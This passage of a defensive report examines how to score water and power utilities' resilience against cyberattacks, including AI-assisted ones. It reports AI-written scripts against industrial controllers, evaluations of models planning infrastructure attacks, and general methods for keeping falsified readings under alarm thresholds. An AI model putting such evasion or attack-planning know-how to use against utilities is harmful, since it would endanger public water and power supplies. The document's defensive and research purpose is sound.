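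The researchers ran 10,201 simulations with different target fluoride levels and errors of up to 10% in the attacker's model. They compared two detectors that read the same falsified data. CUSUM, a standard method, adds up deviations from the expected value. PASAD detects changes in the pattern of readings over time. In the example they show, PASAD raised an alarm soon after the attack began, and CUSUM raised one much later. Across the simulations, the attacker's modelling errors exposed the attack, and larger changes in fluoride made those errors easier to see. Sensor noise and slow changes in the fluoride level helped to hide them. PASAD was more consistent, although CUSUM did better in some cases with small errors.

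A real plant would be harder to imitate than this one. The simulated attacker knew the process delay exactly and was wrong only by a constant factor, whereas real treatment can be nonlinear and change over time. But the simulation also made detection easier, because every run in this comparison used the same random noise and the researchers set the alarm thresholds just above the highest values in runs without an attack. Noise in a real plant varies, so its engineers would need higher thresholds, which would miss more small attacks.

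Mattos and colleagues also reviewed 30 publicly reported cyber incidents at water and wastewater facilities over 11 years. None contaminated the water supply, largely because operators noticed abnormal activity and switched to manual control. These incidents are good evidence that manual control works once someone notices a problem, but they provide little evidence about covert attacks, because a successful one would not have been publicly reported.

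### Measuring the service some other way

The attacker in the fluoride simulation controls the reading but not the water in the pipe. The utility can therefore correct the record with measurements that reach it by another route, such as customers' meters, laboratory samples or a safety sensor with its own wiring and alarm.

Customer meters cost little extra because most utilities already need them for billing, but monthly readings are of little use here. The 340 missing units in the valve example are less than 0.5% of a month's supply of 72,000. Hourly readings would show the 10% drop, but the attacker can forge them too if they travel over the network the attacker controls.

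Laboratory samples are harder to forge remotely, but they are slow. A utility that takes one sample a day and waits another day for the result learns of a change in fluoride after 36 hours on average and 48 at worst. Taking four samples a day would reduce the average only to 27 hours and require four times as many tests. With one sample a day, a test that gives a result within an hour would reduce it to 13 hours, so a small utility might do better to pay for faster tests than for more of them.

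Samples also show only that an attack started sometime between a normal sample and an abnormal one. Suppose the valve attacker had changed the water's quality instead of its flow, and that a sample was normal six hours before hour 0 and another was abnormal at hour 18. If the water recovered at hour 34, an analyst would know only that recovery took between 16 and 40 hours. That range is more useful than the log's exact but false figure of four hours.

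A separate safety sensor is the fastest option and usually the most expensive, because the utility has to buy and maintain one for each important quantity and location. It must not share the main sensor's network or software. Readings from two uncompromised sensors will also differ slightly, so someone has to decide how large a difference justifies stopping the plant.

Cryptography can protect a reading after the sensor has produced it. *zkSTAR* uses mathematical proofs to show that a detector's results follow from an agreed model of the plant. But a calculation can be proved correct even when the reading it uses is false. *zkSTAR* also does not cover gradual attacks by someone who controls the equipment for weeks or months.

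Reconstructing events from outside records can take a lot of work, as it did at the Polish heating plant. Staff reset the damaged controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The intruder had also wrecked the device used to enter the network. Investigators relied partly on logs from the mobile network operator, and their analysis took more than three months. CERT Polska now recommends collecting logs from such entry points centrally. Copies of the logs kept off-site would let staff repair equipment quickly without destroying the evidence of when the attack began.

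An independent measurement that arrives after three months is far too late to help an operator, but engineers can still use it to recalculate a resilience score. To raise an alarm, a utility needs at least one such measurement within hours. A stress test also lets the utility check the error in its own log, because the testers know exactly when they started the disturbance. If the log records the start ten hours late, the recovery times from the utility's past incidents may be too short as well.

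## Repeated and simultaneous attacks carried out with AI

Recovery time and lost area describe one drop in service and one return to normal. The fourth assumption is that nobody interferes with that recovery. Even a utility that knows exactly when an attack began has to find out whether the attacker has finished. AI-conducted attacks, which people plan or carry out with AI, could undermine the assumption by making it easy to strike again or to strike many sites at once.

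### What attackers have done

In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 US water systems with internet-exposed equipment and caused some disruptions, according to CISA figures cited in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they changed the water pressure in some towns. It also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the same time and prompted a four-day shutdown. The incident did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. Nobody has disclosed the type of plant or which devices the hackers reached.

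The evidence that AI played a part comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning published that August by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). It describes attackers who use AI to write scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program, and they look like ordinary monitoring tools. They exploit familiar weaknesses such as outdated software and default passwords. The agencies call the threat active and judge that the attackers are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption, but they don't describe any loss of service caused by the scripts.

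Sabin links the warning to the water attacks because the same kind of device played a key role in them. This makes it plausible that AI contributed to the disruptions, but doesn't prove it.

An intrusion into several government organisations in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026 is better documented. According to Dragos' *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), investigators recovered a large collection of material from the intrusion. It showed that an unknown attacker had used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for core parts of the intrusion, and AI tools to identify and target an industrial environment.

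None of these accounts shows that AI caused an infrastructure service to fail. Experts told Sabin that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how hackers break in. It reduces the time and expertise they need. For example, they no longer have to buy a controller or study its manuals first. Ordinary methods are also still the most common. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 34% of industrial organisations reported an incident in the past year, up from 22% a year earlier. The incident types they named most often were stolen or shared login details and ransomware.

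### What AI has done in tests

Laboratory results are more dramatic. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin reported in October that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of them, a model received information about possible targets and had to plan every step of an attack to reach a given objective.

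Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, did better than those three, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower-scoring frontier models lacked the skill or refused to help.

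Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out, because a planner doesn't have to deal with a controller that restarts unexpectedly or an operator who notices something odd. The 90% is therefore not an estimate of how often such a model could cut off a town's water. On the other hand, Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder thinks a better one would have improved their results.

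The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested execution. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attacked purpose-built practice networks, one of which required seven steps to attack an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the attack produced about the same amount of further progress, and AISI saw no plateau. The newest of the seven models dates from February 2026, so the absolute results are already old, but an attacker can still make more progress by using more computing power. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers later tests, in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

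Officials and industry groups have made claims that go beyond what the tests and documented cases show. According to Shelby, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury warned in May 2026 that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceed those of a skilled human, and that the models work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Roundtables can't establish how often attacks will happen, but the warnings, tests and documented cases all point towards more attempts, made faster and by less skilled people.

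### When the next attack comes before the repair

Suppose an attack cuts a water utility's service from 100 units to 60, and its crews restore 5 units an hour. Service is back to normal after eight hours, and customers have lost 160 unit-hours of service. Over 24 hours, the utility scores 0.933.

Multiplying the loss from one attack by the number of attacks in a day gives the total loss only if each repair finishes before the next attack.

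| Attacks in 24 hours | Time between attacks | Score predicted from one attack | Actual score | Lowest service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.933 | 0.933 | 60 units |
| 3 | 8 hours | 0.800 | 0.800 | 60 units |
| 6 | 4 hours | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 units |

With four hours between attacks, the crews restore 20 of the 40 lost units before the next attack takes out another 40. Service falls to 60, 40 and 20 after the first three attacks, and to zero after the fourth. The utility's equipment and crews are as good as in the first row. Its single-attack score was correct, but it does not account for how long the attacker will wait before attacking again.

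Sabin's October article notes that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an attack that fails may interrupt a process. A utility that counts only successful break-ins would therefore underestimate the number of disturbances. It may also be slow to notice them, and could suffer all six attacks before anyone recognised the first. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that organisations in the SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, compared with more than half in the two previous years.

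### Where service settles under constant attack

If attacks are frequent enough, they resemble a constant drain on the service. The equation that the US Army researchers fitted to their simulated vehicle can describe this case:

dF/dt = (F_N − F)B − FM

F is the current level of service and F_N the normal level. Attacks remove a fraction M of the remaining service each hour, and defences restore a fraction B of the missing service. Service stops changing when the two effects are equal:

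(F_N − F)B = FM

F = F_N × B/(M + B)

With B = 0.8 and M = 0.2 per hour, service settles at 80% of normal. If M doubles to 0.4, it settles at 0.8/1.2, or 67%. To get back to 80%, the defender has to double B to 1.6.

The lost share of normal service follows directly:

(F_N − F)/F_N = M/(M + B)

This is 20% in the first case. Kott and colleagues have the same fraction on the right-hand side of their equation, but the left-hand side divides the loss by the reduced service F instead of by F_N. Dividing by F would give M/B, or 25%.

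Kott and colleagues split M into how often an attack succeeds and how much of the service each success removes, so M doubles if AI lets an attacker succeed twice as often with the same effect each time. The defender can respond by repairing faster or by limiting the damage each success does. In its 2025 survey, SANS found that regulated sites had incidents about as often as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. The comparison doesn't prove that regulation was the cause, but it suggests that a site can reduce the harm without reducing the number of incidents.

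A short test would miss the settled level. Suppose testers attack with M = 0.2 for three hours and then stop, while B stays at 0.8. Service falls to 81% and then recovers, and the score over 24 hours is 0.973. If the attack continues all day with nothing else changed, the score is 0.808.

Service approaches its settled level at a rate of M + B, so there is less time to react when both are larger. With M = 0.2 and B = 0.8, 95% of the change happens in about three hours. If both double, service still settles at 80% but takes half as long to make the same change.

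The model is too simple to forecast what would happen to a real utility. It keeps M and B constant, although crews get tired and a good patch can shut an attacker out permanently. It also assumes that attacks remove a fraction of the remaining service, so service never reaches zero, but an attacker who opens the right breakers can black out a town. Its only experimental support comes from one simulated vehicle, for which the researchers assumed that the attack stopped acting before the defences took over. They have therefore not tested the settled level, which depends on both acting at once. The equation is more useful for comparing options, such as by estimating whether a second repair crew would offset a doubling of attacks.

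### Many sites and one repair crew

B usually describes one system with its own defences, but utilities share suppliers and specialists. Suppose ten small water utilities use the same contractor, whose only crew needs 12 hours to restore a damaged controller. Each utility tests its recovery separately and records 12 hours. If attackers hit all ten at once, the last utility waits 120 hours, and the average wait is 66 hours. A second crew would reduce these figures to 60 and 36 hours.

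The same problem appears in the equation. If four utilities relied entirely on the same people for recovery, and those people split their time equally, each utility's B would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. With M = 0.2, service would settle at 50% in all four. Real utilities would do somewhat better because part of B comes from their own equipment, such as full tanks.

A hurricane can also affect many sites, but utilities it missed often lend crews to those it hit. Attackers who search the internet for one model of controller can choose victims hundreds of miles apart, including the utilities that would have sent help.

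Dependence on suppliers is high. According to Zorz, 58% of respondents to the SANS survey said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% could carry on indefinitely. A vendor disappearing is more extreme than a vendor facing a hundred urgent calls, but both leave a utility waiting for parts or expertise it doesn't have. SANS asked each organisation about itself, so the answers can't show how many rely on the same vendor.

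ML components add another shared dependency. If many utilities buy forecasts from one provider, a manipulated model could give them all misleading forecasts on the same day. Shelby warns that individual organisations can't see this kind of concentration. A regulator could detect it by collecting lists of suppliers and testing a scenario in which several utilities ask the same supplier for help.

### Limits instead of averages

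An impact tolerance is the longest or deepest disruption to a service that an organisation will accept. Because it is a limit, good hours can't offset bad ones as they can in an average. UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service and to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios.

The water utility might decide that service may not stay below 80 units for more than six hours. It would meet this limit after a single attack, since service is back to 80 after four hours, but would clearly exceed it with six attacks a day. Three attacks a day would cause three separate four-hour disruptions, so the utility would stay within its limit even though customers had poor service for half the day. Like a single-event score, the limit misses the combined effect because it starts counting again after each partial recovery. A second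 limit, such as a maximum of eight hours below 80 units in any 24, would fix that.

Limits on downtime don't cover a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. In July 2026 Shelby proposed the AI Resilience Framework, which extends impact tolerances to cover incorrect output. An organisation first lists the AI components behind each important service. It then sorts them by how much the service depends on them and how easily it could manage without them. For each important component, it decides in advance how wrong the output may be before the component counts as failed, and it rehearses the fallback. Finally, it checks whether several services depend on the same provider.

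The water plant with the doctored forecast shows how much the threshold matters. The model predicted 850 cubic metres an hour, and the town used 1,000. If the utility had treated the forecast as failed once demand exceeded it by 10% for two hours, operators would have started the standby well at 08:00. The well would have been running by 10:00, and the tank would not have run dry. But an attacker who knew the rule could have made the model predict 910, just within the threshold. The plant would then have stored only 2,560 of the 3,200 cubic metres it needed, leaving the town 640 short. The reserve of 800 covers an error of only 50 an hour over 16 hours, so the utility needs a threshold of about 5%, even though that would mean more false alarms.

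Shelby wrote the framework for UK financial firms and illustrates it with invented examples, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a control room. The paper mostly treats AI as something an organisation depends on. It leaves for later work the case where an AI-conducted attack disables a service that relies on AI.

Its most useful idea for utilities is probably the strict view of fallbacks. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but the organisation no longer has the staff or skills to use it.

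### Running the plant by hand

For most utilities, the last fallback is manual operation, in which staff open valves and start pumps without the central control system. Its main advantage under repeated attack is that an intruder on the network can't interfere with a valve that someone turns by hand. Manual operation worked in past incidents at water facilities and in the attacks of 2026, but those successes don't show how long staff could run a plant this way.

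SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. The survey covered industrial organisations in general, so the results may differ for power and water utilities. Respondents were also giving their own estimates, and the high number who didn't know suggests that many have never tried.

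Security leaders were far more confident. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers completely compromised the office IT: 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls, and 38% indefinitely on industrial systems cut off from the office network. There is probably a gap between leaders and engineers, as Zorz suggests, but the two groups answered different questions. A plant can lose its office network and still have its control system, and "temporarily" may mean less than 48 hours. SANS also cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller.

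In 2023, 56% of organisations told SANS that they had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The drop from 56% to 15% doesn't mean that the industry has lost most of its ability to operate manually, because an organisation can practise a plan for an afternoon and still be unable to follow it for two days.

Staffing is one reason two days are so much harder. If a plant has six people who can run it manually and needs two on each 12-hour shift, four work shifts every day, which leaves two for repairs and nobody to cover days off. If two fall ill, repairs stop. Manual operation may reduce M in the equation almost to zero, but it also takes people away from the work that makes up B. Many organisations have few staff to spare, since 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create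 severe operational risk.

Regular testing may help organisations recover faster. Among those that test their resilience plans at least once a year and have fully included industrial systems in them, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are again self-assessments, and organisations that test more may also have more money and staff. Many exercises can also go ahead without the staff who would run the plant by hand. The leaders said that only 58% of their tabletop exercises for industrial incidents require plant managers, engineers and operators to take part, while 83% require the corporate IT security team.

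SANS recommends testing every year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. If a utility expects repeated attacks, its test should run through a shift change, and the organisers should stage a second attack while the crew is still repairing the damage from the first.

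## Scoring resilience against an attacker who adapts

Testers who stage a second attack during a test must choose its timing and target. A real attacker would choose both to do the most damage. A resilience score can reflect this if testers search for the most damaging attack instead of averaging results over a list of disturbances.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a utility tests three disturbances. It scores 0.97 when a pump fails, 0.95 in a storm, and 0.60 when its demand forecast is far too low on a very hot day. From past experience, the utility expects these to make up 60%, 35% and 5% of its disturbances. The average score is

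0.60 × 0.97 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.94

An attacker who can cause any of the three will choose the bad forecast every time, so the utility will score 0.60. The 5% is how often the forecast goes that wrong by accident, and it can't be used to estimate how often an attacker will cause the same error.

Including a small probability of attack in the average doesn't help much. If one disturbance in a hundred is deliberate, the average falls only from 0.944 to 0.941. Reporting an average for accidents and a separate worst case for attacks is clearer.

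For an attack budget b, the worst-case score is

R*(b) = min R(a), over all attacks a that cost no more than b

R(a) is the ordinary resilience score after attack a. The attacker's budget could be the number of sensors they can falsify or how much they can change each reading.

### Why a curve is better than one number

R* can only fall or stay level as b grows, because an attacker with a larger b can still use every attack available at a smaller b. The water plant with the doctored forecast shows how much the shape of the curve matters. Here b is the number of cubic metres an hour by which the attacker can lower the forecast on a hot day, and we assume that nobody notices. The table compares the original plant with two possible upgrades: a larger tank that doubles the reserve to 1,600 cubic metres, and a rule that the existing tank must be filled to at least 2,000 cubic metres every night,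 whatever the forecast.

| Budget b (m³ an hour) | R*, original plant | R*, larger reserve | R*, minimum fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| 150 | 0.917 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| 200 | 0.875 | 0.917 | 0.938 |

At an attack budget of 100, the larger reserve is better. At 200, the minimum fill is better, and it is probably much cheaper. The two curves cross at 175, so a utility that tested only one attack budget could buy the wrong upgrade. The original plant's curve goes flat at 200 because the forecast demand is then low enough for the pumps to meet alone. The controller stores only the reserve, and lowering the forecast further does no more harm.

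Published studies rarely contain such curves, but some contain a few points. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which an attack on one solar plant lowered a performance index by 3.8%, and the grid recovered. An attack that combined several methods lowered the index by 27.7% before the grid collapsed, 14.2 seconds into the run. With three times as many plants under attack, the grid collapsed at 11 seconds. The researchers chose these attacks themselves, so a worse attack on the same number of plants might exist.

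### What a search can and can't establish

The same doubt applies to any search. Every attack that testers try gives an upper bound:

R*(b) ≤ R(a)

If the worst of 1,000 attacks leaves a score of 0.80, then R* is at most 0.80. It could be 0.30 if the testers missed a more damaging attack. More searching can lower the measured score but never raise it, so a utility that searches carelessly can get a better score than one that searches well.

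A lower bound requires a calculation that covers all attacks at once. One method in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* computes a region containing every state a hidden attacker could drive the plant into. If that region lies within safe limits, no hidden attack in the model can cross them. The region usually also includes states the attacker can't reach, so the bound may be too pessimistic. The gap between the two bounds, say 0.55 and 0.80, is the most by which the search could have overestimated the score.

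The calculation should also let the defender respond. Suppose a utility has one mobile generator, and an attacker can cut the power to either a hospital or a pumping station. If the generator is connected at the hospital before the attack, the attacker chooses the pumping station. If the utility can send it out after the attack, both sites keep their power. *Robust Optimal Power Flow Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets up one optimisation problem in which the operator schedules the power stations, the attacker picks the worst attack on that schedule, and the operator then limits the damage. In its case studies, the worst attacks severely disrupted the grid, but the response quickly restored safe operation.

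### Measures from control theory

Control engineers have studied worst-case attacks for about two decades. The basic measure in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* is the greatest loss of performance an attacker can cause without setting off an alarm. The alarm threshold therefore acts as the limit on the attack.

One of the review's examples has seven connected water tanks, with an alarm only on the first. An attacker who manipulates the pumps' commands can keep the first tank's deviation below the alarm threshold while the level in the sixth strays far from its target. For some systems the calculated loss is infinite, meaning that in the model an attacker can do unlimited damage without being detected. In practice, physical limits such as tanks overflowing and breakers tripping bound the damage, so an infinite loss indicates a serious weakness but doesn't predict what an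 attack would actually do.

Three other measures are closer to what an operator would want to know.

**Resources for a hidden attack.** This metric is the smallest number of sensors or actuators an attacker has to control to stay hidden. For example, an attacker who falsifies a motor's speed also has to falsify its torque. In a 14-bus grid with five generators, the number ranged from 2 for one generator to 6 for another. The review treats a low number as a sign that an attack is more likely. Adding sensors can raise the number even if the new sensors are unprotected, because the attacker then has more readings to keep consistent.

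For large systems, finding the exact number of devices an attacker needs is computationally intractable, so engineers calculate an upper bound. This bound can overstate the system's security, since the attacker may need fewer devices. The exact number can also change drastically when the grid does, for instance when a small local grid disconnects. Researchers have developed a version of this measure that depends only on which parts of the system influence each other, and it stays valid through such changes.

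The **longest denial of service** is how long an attacker can block messages between the controller and the plant before the control loop becomes unstable. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% in each second without messages and halves in each second with them. If the attacker blocks three seconds out of every four, the deviation is multiplied by 1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.86 in each cycle and shrinks toward zero. If the attacker blocks four seconds out of every five, the factor is 1.04, and the deviation grows without limit.

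**Time before a safety limit** measures how long the system can be under attack before it violates a safety constraint. In the water plant, it is the eight hours before the tank runs dry. This is more useful to a shift supervisor than a score of 0.917.

| Measure | What engineers need to know | Use with an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for a hidden attack | The plant's equations, the alarm's design, and which devices an attacker could reach | Covers the sensors that feed the model, but not weather data or training records |
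| Longest denial of service | How fast the plant drifts without control and how fast the controller corrects it | Mostly by simulation, because a neural network has no fixed strength of correction |
| Time before a safety limit | How the plant responds to the attack, and where the limit lies | The easiest to extend, because testers can time it in a simulator |

The last column is a judgement based on how the measures work. The review itself finds few measures for nonlinear systems under hidden attacks, and it leaves questions open about controllers that learn from data. For example, if the operator has no model of the plant, it isn't clear how much knowledge of the plant to assume the attacker has. A time measured in a simulator is only an upper bound on the time an attacker needs, since another attack might reach the limit sooner.

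Size is another obstacle. For most of the calculations, running time grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of variables, so a system with 100 times as many variables takes at least about a million times as long. A model of the Swedish grid has around 3,100 variables.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

When a system is too complex for such calculations, testers can train a program to look for attacks. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen et al., 2018) proposes using two learning agents that share a simulated grid. The attacker earns rewards for pushing the grid away from normal operation, and the defender earns them for maintaining normal operation. Neither agent has any information that the other exists. As each agent improves, the other faces a harder problem, so the attacks should become more demanding than those on any fixed list.

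They aimed for a worst-case criterion under which the grid's performance, after an initial learning period, stays above a failure threshold whatever the attacker does. They also suggested estimating how much control an attacker could gain before a system fails, which amounts to finding the budget at which the R* curve crosses the threshold.

The first demonstration used a small grid with four generators and six loads. The attacker controlled the transformers' voltage settings, and the defender controlled the generators and loads. The attacker drove the average voltage more than 5% above normal, and Fischer and colleagues found no conclusive reason why the defender lost.

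*The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation* (Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost, 2020) moved the contest to a realistic model of a city's grid. The defender started with 10,000 "coins" and lost some whenever equipment went offline. It lost more for larger generators and loads, and for longer outages. Both sides learned. The attacker won coins in several rounds, and the defender developed countermeasures. However, the agents trained on a reward based on voltage, not coins. An attacker who trained to win coins might have won more, so the result is a loose upper bound on how well the grid would do. Veith and colleagues also didn't estimate how much control the grid could tolerate losing.

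*Learning new attack vectors from misuse cases with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a later study by the same research group, shows how much the search method matters. The attacker controlled solar inverters at three points of a simulated grid, while conventional controllers at four other points tried to hold the voltage steady. The researchers first reproduced a known attack that keeps switching between two extremes, so that the controllers keep correcting in the wrong direction. They then used three learning algorithms to search for attacks under varying sunshine.

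All three attackers reached the same peak voltage, 14.6% above normal. But the one trained with DDPG left the median voltage close to normal, while the other two kept it high. A tester who used only DDPG and scored the median voltage would have thought the grid much safer than it was. The most damaging attacker, trained with TD3, held fixed settings that did at least as much harm as switching back and forth, although the researchers had designed its reward to encourage switching.

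The study left open whether attackers and defenders learn more when they train together than when they train alone. Other studies give better evidence that training against an attacker helps a defender. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), a grid agent trained against a learned attacker had no blackouts in ten test episodes, while every other version had at least one. The sample is small, and an agent with a true blackout rate of 25% would still have no blackouts in ten episodes about one time in 18. *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significantly less unserved energy and load shedding than conventional and other learning methods, with one, two or three pieces of equipment out at once. Unserved energy and load shedding measure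 service, and the number of outages is a simple form of attack budget.

The Oldenburg group has since concentrated on explaining what its agents learn. University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* describes an algorithm that converts an agent's strategy into a decision tree, so that engineers can check which sensor values lead to which action. In one exercise, the attacker learned to exploit a street in Vienna where many residents charge electric cars after work, and the defender developed a counter-strategy that made sense to the researchers. Training from scratch takes several million simulation steps, and Eric Veith, who leads the group, considers tests on a real grid "hardly feasible" for now. According to the group's web page, *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, simulation alone can't show whether an agent has learned a sensible strategy or was lucky in its tests.

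### Does robustness predict resilience?

If agents that withstand an attack also recover well from it, testers could measure one property and infer the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied groups of agents that cooperate to control robot hands, drones, traffic lights or grid voltage. They trained 34 versions of the agents with different settings and ran 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, including random noise, calculated attacks and learned attackers.

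They measured robustness by the reward agents earned while the disturbance continued. To measure resilience, they started a new episode from the state the disturbance had left the system in, and measured the reward agents earned with no further disturbance.

Under mild disturbances, robustness and resilience were correlated, and agents that performed well in normal operation tended to do well on both. Under severe disturbances, the correlation was small. Li and colleagues describe some agents that recovered from many bad states but failed while false readings continued. Others worked reliably under constant disturbance but couldn't recover from an unusual starting point, often because they had rarely encountered one in training. An operator who worries about severe attacks therefore has to test both robustness and resilience.

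Results for one type of attack didn't carry over to others either. Agents that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when given false observations, and agents that coped with a small disturbance to the whole group could fail when a larger one hit a single member. A curve of R* for falsified sensors therefore can't replace one for hijacked controls.

Robustness and resilience also kept changing during training after ordinary performance had levelled off. Saving the version with the best combined result worked better than keeping the last one, and anyone training a grid agent can do this with little extra effort.

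The study has two limitations when applied to infrastructure. It used only two attack budgets, a small one for all agents and one twice as large for a single agent, so it doesn't show how performance falls as the attacker grows stronger. Its resilience tests also removed the disturbance before recovery began, so they can't show how agents would recover while an attack continues.

### Adaptive capacity and margin

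Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose two measures for controllers that learn. The first, adaptive capacity, compares the average squared error before an attack with the error after recovery:

AdC = 1 − E_after / E_before, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The formula doesn't support their reading of a value near 1 as good recovery and a value near 0 as a failure to restore normal performance. A controller with an error of 1 both before and after the attack has recovered completely but scores 0. A controller whose error falls from 4 to 2 scores 0.5, although its error is larger than the first controller's at both times. The score depends on improvement over the period before the attack, so a badly tuned controller has an advantage.

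The second measure, margin to manoeuvre, is more useful:

MaM = (P_max − P) / (P_max − P_min)

P is a quantity such as the load on a power line, and P_max and P_min are its upper and lower limits. A line carrying 90 megawatts, with a maximum of 100 and a minimum of 0, has a margin of 0.1. A performance curve wouldn't show how close the line is to tripping. The formula works only if the danger lies at the upper limit. For voltage, which can also be too low, it would give the full margin of 1 at the lowest permitted value, so engineers should use the distance to the nearer limit. They also need the true value of P, but an attacker may have falsified the reading.

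Garcés and colleagues tested learning controllers on a simple simulated plant with drifting, noisy and frozen sensor readings. The controllers they judged most resilient had been rewarded in training for steadily reducing both current and accumulated error. No single controller was the most resilient, was the most accurate and needed the least computation. The attacks were scripted, so the results don't show how the controllers would perform against an attacker who looks for each one's weak point.

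### Unrealistic attackers, guessed budgets and gaming

Engineers may object that nobody will ever carry out the worst attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* partly supports this objection. Most of the research it covers assumes that the attacker knows the plant exactly, an assumption it calls unrealistic, and defences designed for such an attacker can make normal operation worse.

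Testers can limit the attacker's knowledge as well as access. An attacker who isn't sure how the plant works has to find an attack that stays hidden under every plausible version of the plant, which rules out some of the most damaging attacks. An attack is easier to hide if the operator is unsure too, because the operator may mistake odd readings for errors in the plant's model.

An operator who is unsure about the condition of its own equipment doesn't have to use the worst-case score either. Suppose an old pump's condition is unknown, and the worst attack would leave a score of 0.80 if the pump is sound (a 70% chance), 0.70 if it is worn (25%) and 0.40 if it is about to fail (5%). The expected score is 0.755 and the lowest is 0.40. The average over the worst tenth of cases is 0.55, a compromise that the review calls conditional value at risk. These probabilities describe the pump, which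 engineers can inspect, so no one has to guess what the attacker will choose.

Attack budgets are mostly guesses. A curve across attack budgets makes this less of a problem, because a utility can report the smallest budget that breaks its service limit and let others judge whether an attacker could reach it. That judgement remains difficult, partly because the number of sensors an attacker must falsify can be a poor measure of difficulty. If six sensors have the same default password, one break-in may be enough to falsify them all. The budget should therefore count the separate obstacles an attacker has to overcome, and engineers should revise it when AI makes one of them easier.

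Publishing a score could also help attackers, since a low score points to an easy target. A regulator could instead receive the full curve and the attacks used to produce it in confidence, and publish only whether the utility passed. Customers and researchers would then have to trust the regulator's judgement. Veith and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also misuse the tools by discarding the defender and using the trained attacker against real infrastructure, and none of these studies shows how to prevent that.

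Utilities may also try to game the score, which is easy because the score is an upper bound. A utility could search briefly with a weak algorithm and report that it found nothing serious, or prepare only for the attacks it knows the regulator uses. An independent tester should therefore run the search with several algorithms and keep some attacks secret until the test. The published result should state how long the search ran and whether it was still finding worse attacks when it stopped.
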